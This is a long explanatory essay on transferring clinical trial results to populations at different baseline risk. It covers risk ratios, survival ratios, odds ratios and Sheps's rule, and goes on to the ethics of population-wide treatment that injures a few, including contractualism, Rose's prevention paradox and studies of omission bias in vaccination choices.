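Averaging also ignores the possibility of learning more. One university health system decided to prepare for vaccination but not to begin unless a case occurred anywhere in the world, the government gave it information about a serious risk, or someone found the virus outside the two approved laboratories. It could then act on events that anyone could recognise, without having to estimate a probability that nobody could know. Waiting is a good plan if a hospital would probably get some warning, but a poor one if the first patient might arrive there.

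A government that starts vaccinating can decide beforehand when to stop and reconsider. Reviewers recommended this after the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, and the Institute of Medicine thought the end of the first phase in 2003 would have been a natural time for such a pause.

No outbreak came, but that is weak evidence that the programme was a mistake. If the chance of an outbreak had been 1%, there would still have been none 99 times out of 100.

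### Safer vaccines

The manufacturer of the old vaccine grew the virus on the shaved skin of calves. According to *The Future of Smallpox Vaccination*, regulators would be unlikely to approve this method today. The replacement, ACAM2000, is made in laboratory-grown cells but still contains live vaccinia that multiplies in the body. MVA is a larger improvement. It is a weakened strain that cannot multiply in human cells, so it should not spread through the skin of someone with eczema or infect a relative. American regulators approved a vaccine based on MVA in 2019.

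If MVA is ten times less likely to kill, the break-even probability for vaccinating the public against a very large outbreak falls from 2% to 0.2% in the round-number example. Schable, a CDC official, told Relias Media's *IOM* that with a very safe vaccine "you could say, 'Vaccinate everybody'" and remove the threat.

Nobody has shown directly that MVA causes fewer deaths than the old vaccine. The old vaccine killed only about one person per million, so by the rule of three, researchers would have to follow 30 million people with no deaths to show that a new one is ten times safer. We expect fewer deaths from MVA mainly because the virus cannot multiply. MVA also requires two doses four weeks apart, which makes it less suitable for people who have just been exposed. A government could therefore sensibly offer MVA to laboratory workers and response teams in advance and keep a single-dose live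 vaccine for an emergency.

These vaccines also protect against mpox, a related disease that people still catch. WHO's *Global initiative launched to improve access to mpox vaccines* (2026) reports 190,683 confirmed cases and 529 deaths between January 2022 and July 2026, and describes a new vaccine stockpile for countries with outbreaks. People at high risk of mpox can now benefit from vaccination even if smallpox never returns.

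## Whether a trial result holds for people at a different level of risk

The planners of smallpox vaccination in 2002 knew how well the vaccine worked but not how likely people were to need it. More often, doctors can measure a population's baseline risk but are unsure whether the relative risk reduction applies, because it comes from a trial in other people. They usually multiply the two anyway. Cochrane's handbook and GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, both recommend this, as Huitfeldt notes in *Mindel C. Sheps* (2023).

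### When a relative effect carries over

The multiplication gives the right answer only if the drug prevents the same fraction of bad outcomes in both populations. That fraction can differ because people at low risk often fall ill for different reasons than people at high risk. Suppose a drug prevents 80% of strokes from clots and none from bleeding. It would prevent 60% of all strokes in a population where clots cause three quarters of them, but only 40% where clots cause half. A similar difference may partly explain why Paxlovid had a smaller relative effect in the later trials, which counted hospital admissions unrelated to COVID-19.

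Researchers can allow for such differences if they know about them. *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures* (2026) applies the results of a lung cancer screening trial to a wider American population. The method's main attraction is that, to carry over a risk ratio, researchers have to adjust only for characteristics that change the relative effect, which are far fewer than those that affect the risk. However, they have to know what those characteristics are. Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020), in *The PATH Statement Explanation and Elaboration Document*, call a constant relative effect "a strong assumption" and want researchers to test it in randomised data.

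### One trial and four predictions

The same question arises for side-effects, where the answer matters more. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2018), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, imagine a trial in which 2% of untreated people and 3% of treated people have a side-effect. In another population, 10% of untreated people have it. How many would have it if they took the drug?

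Whether a trial result holds for people at a different level of risk depends on which measure researchers assume is the same for them as for the people in the trial. The risk ratio compares the shares of people in each trial group who have the side-effect. The survival ratio compares the shares who escape it, and keeps that name even when the outcome isn't death. The risk difference is the gap between the percentages who have the side-effect in each group. The odds ratio compares the odds of the side-effect, which are the probability of having it divided by the probability of not having it.

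| Measure | In the trial | In the new population | Extra cases per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 3% ÷ 2% = 1.5 | 10% × 1.5 = 15% | 500 |
| Survival ratio | 97% ÷ 98% = 0.990 | 90% × 0.990 = 89.1% escape, so 10.9% do not | 92 |
| Risk difference | 3% − 2% = 1 point | 10% + 1 point = 11% | 100 |
| Odds ratio | (3 ÷ 97) ÷ (2 ÷ 98) = 1.515 | odds of (10 ÷ 90) × 1.515 = 0.168, so 0.168 ÷ 1.168 = 14.4% | 441 |

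All four measures fit the trial perfectly, but the number needed to harm in the new population is 20 with a constant risk ratio and 109 with a constant survival ratio. A constant risk ratio can also produce impossible answers. At a baseline risk of 70%, it would mean that 105% of treated people had the side-effect.

There is a good argument for 10.9%. If the drug never prevents the side-effect, it can change the outcome only for people who would otherwise have escaped it. In the trial, 98% of people would have escaped it, and the drug caused it in about one in 98 of them. In the new population, 90% would escape it without the drug, so if the drug again causes it in one in 98 of them, the risk rises by about 0.9 percentage points. For the risk to reach 15%, the drug would have to cause the side-effect in five of every 90, a share more than five times as large, merely because the side-effect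 is more common for other reasons.

### Counting the living or the dead

Mindel Sheps, a Canadian doctor and biostatistician, made this argument in her 1958 article "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?" She proposed counting the people who have a bad outcome when the treatment prevents it, and the people who avoid it when the treatment causes it.

One of Sheps's examples was the polio vaccine. Suppose that 40 of every 10,000 children would get polio without it and 10 with it. The vaccine then protects three quarters of the children who would have got polio. It also raises the number who stay well by 0.3%, from 9,960 to 9,990, but this percentage is not the share of any group that the vaccine helped, because the 30 children it protected were not among the 9,960. For smoking, Sheps based the calculation on the people who would otherwise have lived, because they are the only ones smoking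 can kill.

The idea is older than her article. Huitfeldt traces it to W. S. Abbott, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, who in 1925 needed to measure how well insect sprays worked. Some insects die without any spray, so Abbott calculated what share of the others the spray killed. Toxicologists, psychologists and statisticians have since rediscovered the rule. Huitfeldt takes this as a sign of its merit, though it may just be a natural rule to think of.

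Russian roulette is an especially clear example of why to count survivors. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, imagine a trial that assigns some people to play once and then counts deaths over 28 days. A player with a 10% risk of dying from something else has a total risk of 25%, because the gun kills one sixth of the 90% who would have lived. A player with a 70% risk has a total risk of 75%. The risk ratio is 2.5 for the first player and 1.07 for the second, and the risk difference falls from 15 percentage points to 5. Only the survival ratio is the same for both, at five sixths.

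### A switch that some people have

Drugs are more complicated than revolvers, so applying Sheps's rule to them requires a biological reason. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, suggest that a drug affects only people who have an unseen characteristic, such as a gene, that works as a switch.

Suppose that 1% of people have a gene that makes them react badly to penicillin. The gene is harmless in anyone who does not take the drug. If it is equally common in people at high and low risk of allergic reactions, then:

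risk with the drug = baseline risk + (1 − baseline risk) × share with the switch

The survival ratio is therefore 1 minus the share with the switch, or 0.99, whatever the baseline risk.

Penicillin also prevents rheumatic fever after a throat infection, but only if the bacteria are susceptible to it. This time the switch is in the bacteria, and the formula is:

risk with the drug = baseline risk × (1 − share with the switch)

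If 80% of the people who would get rheumatic fever have a susceptible strain, the risk ratio is 0.2 at every baseline risk.

A constant risk ratio for the allergic reactions would require a much stranger gene that protected people from every allergic reaction as long as they never took penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that such a useful gene would long ago have spread to everyone. A gene for penicillin allergy could survive in a few people because our ancestors did not take penicillin. This argument is plausible for modern drugs but does not apply to everything people are exposed to. Our distant ancestors could make their own vitamin C, for example, so the effect of fruit on scurvy might follow a different rule.

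The choice between a constant risk ratio and a constant survival ratio can change medical advice. An Israeli study found that heart inflammation was 3.2 times as common after Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, or about 2.7 extra cases per 100,000 people. Suppose a patient already has a 1% risk of heart inflammation for some other reason. If the risk ratio is constant, the vaccine raises this risk to 3.2%, which might be a good reason to refuse it. If the survival ratio is constant, the vaccine raises the risk to 1.0027%, an increase about 800 times smaller. Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that the true figure could lie in between if whatever makes the patient prone to heart inflammation also makes the vaccine more dangerous.

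For rare side-effects, a constant survival ratio is almost the same as a constant risk difference. Sheps's rule therefore supports the usual method of Glasziou and Irwig, which assumes that the relative benefit and the absolute harm are both constant.

### Where the switch model fails

Some drugs both cause and prevent the same outcome. Amiodarone, a heart drug, stops dangerous rhythms in some patients and starts them in others. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson give an example in which a drug prevents the outcome in 95% of the people who would have had it but causes it in 1% of everyone else. At a baseline risk of 0.5%, the drug doubles the risk to about 1%. At a baseline risk of 5%, it lowers the risk to 1.2%. Someone who applied the first result to the second population would reject a drug that cuts that population's risk by about three quarters.

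The switch may also be more common in people already at high risk. Aspirin, for example, causes more extra bleeds in people already prone to bleeding. Assuming the same added risk for everyone would therefore underestimate the harm to them, though assuming a constant risk ratio may overestimate it.

The switch model gives little reason to expect a constant risk ratio for deaths from all causes, because a drug can be enough to prevent rheumatic fever but no drug prevents every kind of death. This weakens the theoretical case for applying one country's 14% reduction in child deaths to another country, as the azithromycin calculations do, although the reduction may still turn out to be similar.

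The trait that determines how a person responds to a drug may be more common in one population than in another. Rifampin with pyrazinamide seemed no more dangerous than isoniazid in people with HIV, but it caused severe liver injuries when doctors later gave it to people without HIV. No choice of effect measure would have predicted these injuries from the main trial.

### The argument over odds ratios

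Doi and colleagues have argued since 2020 that researchers should use odds ratios instead of risk ratios. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) summarises their reasoning. A risk cannot exceed 100%, so a risk ratio of 1.5 is impossible at a baseline risk above 67%, whereas an odds ratio of 1.5 is possible at any baseline risk between 0 and 100%. They conclude that the odds ratio, unlike the risk ratio, is "portable" between populations.

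This is a sound objection to using the risk ratio for harms, but it doesn't apply to Sheps's rule, which never gives a risk below zero or above 100%. There is also no reason to infer that real drugs have a constant odds ratio just because one is always possible.

The odds ratio has a further defect, which statisticians call non-collapsibility. Suppose half of a population has a 20% baseline risk and half has 80%, and a drug has an odds ratio of 0.25 in each half. It lowers the first risk to 5.9% and the second to 50%. In the whole population the risk falls from 50% to 27.9%, an odds ratio of 0.39. By this measure, the drug appears weaker in the whole population than in either half. By contrast, the overall risk ratio, 0.56, lies between those of the two halves, 0.29 and 0.63.

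A trial's overall odds ratio therefore depends on how varied its participants were, even if the drug works equally well in all of them. *Effect modification and non-collapsibility leads to conflicting treatment decisions* (2024) gives an example in which altering only the baseline risk changes which of two treatments has the better overall odds ratio. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur, has the same defect, according to *Transporting summary measures of relative effects from randomised trials* (2026). A doctor can avoid some of the problem by using the odds ratio for one kind of patient, but few trials are large enough to estimate that well.

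Huitfeldt and colleagues also reply with a proof. If two populations have different baseline risks but the same share of people with the switch, the odds ratio cannot be the same in each population and in the two combined, unless the drug does nothing. An odds ratio could still be roughly constant for some other reason, but nobody has proposed a general biological mechanism that would make it so.

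Odds and probabilities are almost equal when outcomes are rare, so the dispute matters little in those cases, but it matters a great deal for hospital patients with a one in four risk of death.

### What surveys of trials find

Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference on mathematical grounds, because it is the only one of these measures that can separate a drug's effect from the baseline risk both within groups and in the whole population. A real drug's risk difference can still vary with baseline risk. In the blood-pressure trials that Cook described, which Colnet and colleagues also use, the risk ratio was 0.6 at both levels of risk, but the risk difference was 0.6 percentage points at the lower level and 8 at the higher.

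The largest survey found a similar pattern. In *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022) reanalysed 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews and measured how much the results varied between trials beyond chance. The risk difference varied noticeably more than the risk ratio and odds ratio in about 40% of the meta-analyses and noticeably less in 10% to 15%. The two ratios varied about equally.

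This is useful but fairly weak evidence for multiplying by a relative effect. Tests for variation are more sensitive on some scales than on others, which could account for part of the gap. Trials also differ in doses, patients and quality, so the variation between them does not come only from baseline risk. More importantly, Zhao and colleagues did not separate benefits from harms or examine the survival ratio, so their survey is not a test of Sheps's rule for side-effects. Huitfeldt and colleagues cite an earlier study by Deeks as convincing evidence that the risk ratio is stable for treatments that reduce risk, but they admit that they have no comparable evidence for harms.

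### Why one-factor subgroups mislead

Researchers can look for differences in a drug's effect within a trial instead of assuming the effect is constant. They usually compare men with women, then old with young, then people with and without diabetes. If they make ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Real differences are also easy to miss. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a drug's overall effect has only about a 29% chance of detecting a difference of the same size between two equal halves of its participants.

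Even without these errors, dividing people by one factor at a time can hide those who should not have the drug. Suppose four risk factors each double the risk of disease, and each is present in half the population, independently of the others. People with none have a risk of 0.25%, and people with all four have a risk of 4%. If researchers divide the population by any one factor, the average risk is 1.7% in people with it and 0.8% in people without it. Both are above the break-even risk of 0.6% in the opening example, so every subgroup seems to benefit. But 31% of the population has at most one risk factor, and therefore a risk of 0.5% or less, so the drug does them more harm than good. Real risk factors tend to occur together (*Beyond One-Variable-at-a-Time Subgroup Analyses*), which widens the gap between the people at highest and lowest risk.

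A panel of 16 experts recommended in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement* (Kent, Paulus and colleagues, 2020) that researchers combine all the important risk factors into one score, preferably one that others have already tested. Researchers then divide the participants by predicted risk, for example into quarters, and report the relative benefit, absolute benefit and serious harms in each group. If no suitable score exists, they can develop one from the trial itself, using both the treated and untreated participants. A score based only on the untreated participants tends to fit them too closely, which can create false differences in benefit.

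The panel mentions RITA-3, a trial that compared invasive treatment with a more cautious approach in patients with a threatened or actual heart attack. The one eighth of patients at highest risk had about eight times as many bad outcomes as the quarter at lowest risk. Invasive treatment did more good than harm in the highest-risk patients but did not benefit those at low risk.

The PATH statement also covers effect modelling, in which researchers model how a drug's relative effect varies with several patient characteristics. This can reveal that a drug works only in people with a certain blood marker, which a risk score might miss. It also produces many false findings, so the panel recommends it mainly where there is already strong evidence that a characteristic changes the drug's relative effect.

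### How often the relative effect varies

Dorresteijn, Visseren and colleagues (2011), in *Estimating treatment effects for individual patients*, tested the simple multiplication in a trial of the statin rosuvastatin in 17,802 healthy people. They multiplied each person's predicted risk by 0.56, the trial's overall relative effect, and compared this method with a model that allowed the effect to vary. Choosing whom to treat by either method gave about the same net benefit. Only 391 people in the trial had a cardiovascular event, so the comparison could have missed moderate differences.

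More recent results are mixed. In the review by Selby and colleagues, 23 of 31 analyses that used risk scores reported differences in benefit. In 13 of these, only the absolute benefit varied, as the simple multiplication predicts. Prostate cancer surgery, for example, had the same relative effect at every level of risk but almost no absolute benefit for the lowest-risk patients. In the other ten, the relative effect seemed to vary too. It was greatest at high risk in five, at intermediate risk in three and at low risk in two.

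Implanted defibrillators mainly helped heart-failure patients at fairly high risk of death, but not those at the very highest risk. Some patients may be so ill that treatment comes too late. In hospital patients with COVID-19, a high dose of the blood thinner heparin seemed to help those at lower risk and harm those at the highest risk.

Selby and colleagues judged the differences credible in 20 of the 23 analyses based on risk scores, but in only 10 of the 31 based on effect modelling. Like the review's other figures, these counts are a poor guide to trials in general. Some analysts applied effect modelling to the same trial data and reached opposite conclusions.

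Even some of the findings they accepted seem doubtful. One reanalysis of an aspirin trial in older people found that the drug lowered the risk of death, dementia or disability by 15 percentage points in the fifth at highest risk, although the trial had found no overall difference. For both results to be exactly right, aspirin would have to raise the risk in everyone else by nearly 4 points on average.

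If the relative effect varies with risk, the trial's overall figure mostly reflects the effect in people at high risk, because most of the bad outcomes occur in them. Suppose that half the participants have a 9% risk, which the drug halves, and the other half have a 1% risk, which it doesn't change. The overall risk falls from 5% to 2.75%, a relative reduction of 45%. A doctor who applies this figure to the low-risk half will expect to prevent 45 bad outcomes per 10,000 people but will prevent none. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) discusses the related mistake of confusing the average of individual relative risks, which is 0.75 in this example, with the relative risk of the whole population, which is 0.55.

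### How far the break-even risk moves

In the opening example, a drug halved a 2% risk of disease and seriously injured 0.3% of the people who took it, so the break-even risk was 0.6%. Applying the benefit to other populations with an odds ratio instead of a risk ratio gives the same figure. A constant risk difference or survival ratio can't be used here, because at a baseline risk of 0.6% either would imply a negative number of cases. Even if the drug prevented every case, the break-even risk would be 0.3%. If it prevented only 30% of cases in people at lower risk, the break-even risk would rise to 1%.

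The assumption about harm can change the result further. Suppose the injury affected 0.3% of people in the trial who did not take the drug and 0.6% of those who did. The table shows the break-even risk in populations where the injury is more or less common without the drug, assuming the drug still halves the risk of disease.

| Injured without the drug | Harm has a constant risk difference or survival ratio | Harm has a constant risk ratio or odds ratio |
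|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Knowing how the drug injures people helps doctors choose a column. The first better suits a drug that causes an allergic reaction in a fixed share of people, and the second a drug that worsens an existing tendency to bleed. If nobody knows the mechanism, doctors can calculate both.

For the population with a 0.4% risk of disease, the decision to treat can depend on which assumption is used. The drug prevents 20 cases per 10,000 people. If 0.1% of people would have the injury without the drug, the drug injures another 30 under the first assumption but only 10 under the second. At a 2% risk of disease, the drug prevents 100 cases per 10,000. Even if 0.9% of people would have the injury without the drug and the drug doubles that risk, it injures another 90 and is still slightly better than no treatment.

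## Whether a favourable sum justifies harming people who were well

Even if doctors know that a trial result applies to their patients and that the drug prevents more harm than it causes, most of the people it injures would have stayed well without it. Most of them are also not the people it saves. Whether the gain to some justifies the injury to others is a moral question, and philosophers answer it in several ways.

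Two versions of the opening example help show how their answers differ. In both, 10,000 people have a 2% risk of disease, and a drug prevents 100 cases but causes 30 injuries as bad as the disease. In the equal-risk version, everyone has a 0.3% risk of injury. In the marker version, 100 people carry a genetic marker that raises their risk of injury to 29%, and everyone else's risk is close to zero.

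| Group | People | Chance that the drug spares them the disease | Chance that it injures them | Cases prevented | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk: everyone | 10,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 100 | 30 |
| Marker: carriers | 100 | 1% | 29% | 1 | 29 |
| Marker: everyone else | 9,900 | 1% | 0.01% | 99 | 1 |

If doctors can find the carriers and leave them out, as health workers in Cameroon did with people who had high Loa loa counts, the net gain rises from 70 to 98 and there is little to dispute. The decision is harder when carriers can't be left out, as when the government must either put the drug in the water supply or do without it.

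### Better prospects for everyone

The best argument for treating everyone is that the drug can be the better bet for each person. Someone who cared only about their own health would accept a 0.3% risk of injury for a 1% chance of avoiding an equally bad disease. In the equal-risk version, all 10,000 people are in this position. The 30 who are injured were very unlucky, but withholding the drug to protect them would have given those same 30 people worse prospects.

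This argument relies on the rule that a decision-maker should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than any other option does. Rüger (2018) calls this the ex ante Pareto principle in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

The principle does not cover the marker version, because the drug makes the carriers' prospects far worse. The drug's supporters can still point out that the cases it prevents outnumber the injuries it causes by 70, and that people who did not yet know whether they had the marker would all vote for it. But the carriers do know, so the government can no longer tell them that the drug is better for them, only that it is better for other people. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, describes the standard objection that the supporters' kind of reasoning treats everyone's benefits and burdens as if they all belonged to one person.

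### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Many people think that causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. Almost everyone would forbid a surgeon to kill a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients. Unlike a disease, a doctor can violate a person's rights over their own body. On this view, the harm weight should be above 1 even when the injury and the disease are equally bad for the person who has them.

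Nobody has a principled way to decide how far above 1 the weight on harms should be, whether 1.1 or 10. In both versions of the example, the drug remains worth giving at any weight up to 3.3, but a weight of 2 would cancel aspirin's net benefit in the 2009 meta-analysis, in which it prevented 6 vascular events for every 3 major bleeds it caused.

A higher weight also has the same effect in both versions, since both have 30 injuries. Most people would find the marker version much more troubling, so something besides the difference between causing and allowing harm must be bothering them.

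The comparison with the surgeon is also weaker than it looks, because the surgeon needs the visitor to die, whereas the drug would save just as many people if it injured nobody. Giving extra weight to harm caused by treatment makes least sense when an adult is deciding whether to take a pill. The stroke it might prevent and the bleed it might cause would both happen to that adult, who has little reason to mind the bleed more just because a doctor caused it. The extra weight makes more sense when someone else decides, such as a parent or a water company.

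### Justifying the drug to each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, a theory that prohibits adding up benefits across people. It holds that an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit it. People may object only on their own behalf, and the strongest single objection decides the matter, so under this theory preventing a million headaches never justifies letting one person die.

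The strength of a person's objection to a risky drug can depend on whether we assess it before or after we know the outcome. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains that Scanlon, in his 1998 book, judged principles ex post, by how people's lives turn out under them. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging them ex ante, by the prospects they give each person beforehand. On Frick's view, a person with a 0.1% risk of death has an objection only a thousandth as strong as that of someone facing certain death.

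Frick's main example is a virus that will kill a million children unless the government produces a vaccine. Rüger sets out three vaccines from Frick's discussion:

| Vaccine | Result | Judged by prospects | Judged by outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | Second | Best |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance that the vaccine fails and the virus kills them | Best | Worse than vaccine 1 |
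| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, but the vaccine cannot work for 1,000 known children, who die | Worst | Worse than vaccine 1 |

If life with a paralysed leg is four fifths as good as life in full health, a child's expected well-being is 8 out of 10 with vaccine 1, which leaves every child with a paralysed leg, and 9.99 with vaccine 2. Anyone choosing for one child would pick vaccine 2, and Frick argues that choosing for a million children is the same choice made a million times. If the vaccines are judged by their outcomes, however, about 1,000 children die with vaccine 2, and each of them has a stronger objection to it than any child with a paralysed leg has to vaccine 1. The government would then have to choose vaccine 1 and leave a million children with a paralysed leg, which is very hard to believe.

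Vaccine 2 fails to save some children from the virus, whereas a toxic drug itself causes harm. Someone who thinks that causing harm is especially bad could accept vaccine 2 and still refuse a vaccine whose side-effect killed one child in 1,000. Frick's argument about choosing for one child works equally well for both vaccines, but the example is appealing partly because the virus causes the deaths.

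If we judge the drug by how it changes each person's prospects, we distinguish the two versions of the water-supply case as most people would. When everyone faces the same risk, nobody has a good objection to the drug. In the version with the marker, the drug worsens each carrier's prospects by 28 percentage points, while withholding it would worsen nobody else's by more than 1 point, so the carriers have the stronger objection.

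Judging by outcomes gives the same answer in both versions. The injury and the disease are equally bad, so the strongest objections on each side are equal. Scanlon allowed numbers to break such ties, which favours the 100 people over the 30. If the injury were much worse than the disease, though, one victim's objection could be enough to reject the drug, however many cases it prevented and whether or not that victim had been at special risk.

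### Objections to judging by prospects

Scanlon originally rejected this approach because it seemed to allow appalling rules, such as one that lets a government pick a few people at random and force them to undergo dangerous medical experiments. If the research helped enough people, the rule would improve everybody's prospects, so nobody could object to it beforehand.

One answer is that agreeing to a risk in advance does not settle what others may do to a particular person later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed. Yet they would still allow an ambulance driver to brake for a pedestrian ahead, even if five patients died because of the delay. A clinic can likewise be justified in starting 1,000 people on isoniazid, but once one patient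 shows signs of liver failure, the doctor has to stop the drug for that patient, whatever the odds were at the start.

Sophia Reibetanz Moreau's example of a landmine is harder to answer. One hundred labourers are about to work in a field, and one of them is certain to step on the mine. You could remove it, but you would catch pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury from the mine. Each labourer has a 1% risk of injury, so each one's objection to your leaving the mine there is only a tenth as strong as your objection to removing it. If we judge objections by each person's prospects, you may leave it there, even though one labourer is certain to be seriously injured.

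The most important objection for medicine concerns victims nobody can identify. If there is no test for the marker, everyone's estimated risk is 0.3% again, and on Frick's view the drug becomes acceptable. Rüger imagines that doctors have tested a million children and found 1,000 for whom a vaccine cannot work, but a computer failure has destroyed the names. Rüger sees no reason why losing the names should make it right to give the vaccine if it was wrong while they were on file, and concludes that contractualists should return to some form of judging by outcomes.

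Steuwer also focuses on prospects, but uses each person's real risk instead of the estimate. In Steuwer's main case, the government can stop a deadly comet-borne infection either by releasing a hazard that will make one named man lose a leg, or by releasing dust over 40 million Californians. The dust will kill one of them, who has a rare genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who this person is, but they already exist and are certain to die if the dust is released, so Steuwer gives them a full objection to it. If a roulette wheel picked the victim instead, each Californian's objection would be only one 40-millionth as strong.

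This distinction could matter a lot, because few side-effects are likely to be purely random. If a hidden gene determines who reacts badly to a drug, as in Huitfeldt's switch model, a risk that looks small and equal for everyone is really a large risk to a few people. Taken alone, this would give those people a strong objection to almost any toxic drug. But hidden traits may also determine who would fall ill without the drug, and those people have equally strong objections to going untreated. If traits fully determine both outcomes, the choice is between 100 people certain to fall ill and 30 certain to be injured. Steuwer allows numbers to count among objections of similar strength, so on this view giving the drug would probably be justified.

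Frick would accept the drug without a test if finding the carriers cost too much. That seems reasonable if the cost really is prohibitive, but a health ministry should not be able to make a programme acceptable just by declining to pay for a cheap test.

### Where contractualists stand now

In *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) changed his position and accepted that risks should sometimes be assessed ex ante, before the outcome is known. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most contractualists now judge by people's prospects or by a combination of prospects and outcomes. Suikkanen's combination lets people object both to what happened to them and to the risks they had to live with.

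Frick admits that judging by prospects can go too far. Suppose a mining company can either rescue one trapped miner or spend the money cutting the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for others. With 100 others, the safety work would save two lives on average, and Frick would rescue the trapped miner, who faces certain death. With 1,000 others, it would save 20, and Frick thinks those lives could outweigh the miner's stronger claim. Rüger replies that people who judge by outcomes can make the same kind of exception, for example to avoid paralysing a million children.

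*Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020) points out that people differ in how much risk they will accept, so some could reasonably reject the limits on risk set by two existing versions of contractualism. It defends a version that takes these differences into account. In *Trading off lives and livelihoods*, Bognar argues against using contractualism to weigh lives against social and economic harm in public health emergencies.

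Compensation is a separate problem for the view that a policy should be judged by each person's prospects. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people like Jeb each have a one in a million risk of this. If Jeb could legitimately object only to a tiny risk, it is difficult to explain why anyone owes him compensation for a whole arm. Supporters of the view could reply that people would prefer a promise of full compensation to a small payment for the risk. About ten of the ten million are likely to be injured, and paying those ten £1 million each costs the same as paying everyone £1, but is obviously better. The same reasoning suggests that a mass treatment programme should set aside money for the people it injures.

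### Many people at small risk

A health service that can't treat everyone may have to choose between the people at highest risk and the larger number at low risk. In 1985 Geoffrey Rose argued that more cases often come from the larger group. In his clearest example, Down's syndrome, mothers under 30 had a risk of 0.7 per 1,000 births, but they had 78% of the babies and so accounted for 51% of the cases. Mothers aged 40 or over had roughly twenty times the risk, but they had 1% of the births and accounted for 13% of the cases.

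Rose concluded that finding and treating people at high risk could never prevent more than part of the disease in a population. He also wanted governments to change the whole population's habits and exposures, such as smoking and diet. He calculated that lowering everyone's blood pressure by 10 mm Hg would prevent about 30% of the deaths attributable to blood pressure.

A measure that greatly benefits a population offers little to each person who takes part, a drawback Rose called the prevention paradox. Most people who wear a seat belt for life never need it. Both can be true because treating 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of benefit prevents about 100 cases. The small benefit to each person helps explain why patients lose interest, and why doctors do too, since they rarely see the illnesses they prevent.

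Rose did not think this justified giving drugs to everyone. When each person's expected benefit is small, a small risk can easily outweigh it. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol drug clofibrate seemed to kill more people than it saved, with about one fatal complication per 1,000 people a year. He therefore distinguished between removing an unnatural exposure, such as smoking, which is presumably safe, and adding something new, such as a drug, whose promoters must prove that it is safe. (He put jogging in the same category as drugs.)

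John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, sees a conflict between two attractive principles, saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. Suppose a drug halves a person's risk, and a budget can cover either 100 people with a 20% risk or, with a cheaper version, 10,000 people with a 1% risk. Treating the first group prevents 10 cases and treating the second prevents 50. But each person's risk falls by 10 percentage points in the first group and by only half a point in the second, so anyone who judges strictly by individual prospects has to treat the 100 and accept 40 more cases. John argues that judging this way matches people's intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not in all of them.

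Targeting treatment by a score can also leave people out, because it only helps those who come to be scored. *Sick individuals and sick populations*, a reassessment of Rose's argument 20 years later, supports using both individual and population approaches but warns that relying too much on individual treatment could widen health inequalities.

### Experiments on reluctance to vaccinate

Some psychologists think that the special weight people give to causing harm is a mistake. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that would kill 10 in 10,000 young children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself be fatal. Participants were given vaccine death rates from 0 to 10 in 10,000 and ticked every rate at which they would vaccinate their own child. They did the same for a law requiring vaccination. Someone who only wanted the child to survive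 would vaccinate at any rate up to 9 in 10,000.

The table shows the average of the highest rates that 20 participants accepted.

| What participants knew about the vaccine | For their own child | For a law |
|---|---|---|
| Side-effects can kill | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Side-effects can kill only 100 susceptible children in 10,000, and no test is available | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a body chemical named as the reason | 3.2 | 3.1 |
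| No side-effects, but it can fail to prevent fatal flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

Ritov and Baron call this reluctance omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm that results from doing nothing. Accepting at most 5.5 deaths to prevent 10 implies a harm weight of about 1.8. But participants fell well short of 9 even when the vaccine could not kill anyone, so more than half of their reluctance had some other cause. Perhaps they wanted a clear margin of benefit before bothering to vaccinate.

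The implied weight also depends greatly on how the question is asked. In another experiment, 40 people considered a vaccine that would kill 10 in 100,000 children and stated how deadly the flu would have to be before they would vaccinate. Their average answer was about 2,600 deaths in 100,000, which implies a harm weight of roughly 260. A few extreme answers may have raised the average. Experiments like these are not a sound basis for choosing the harm weight for a real programme.

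The effect of the susceptible group resembles the philosophers' case of the unidentifiable minority. The child's overall chance of dying was the same, and participants could not find out whether their child was susceptible, yet 12 of the 20 became less willing to vaccinate and only 2 became more willing. Ritov and Baron attribute this to a habit of waiting for missing information, which is sensible only when the information can be obtained. Steuwer's argument offers a possible defence of caution about the law, since the susceptible children have a stronger objection than the others. That defence does not apply to a parent deciding for one child, who has no conflict between children to resolve. Participants were about equally reluctant in both roles, so moral concern for a minority is unlikely to be the main explanation.

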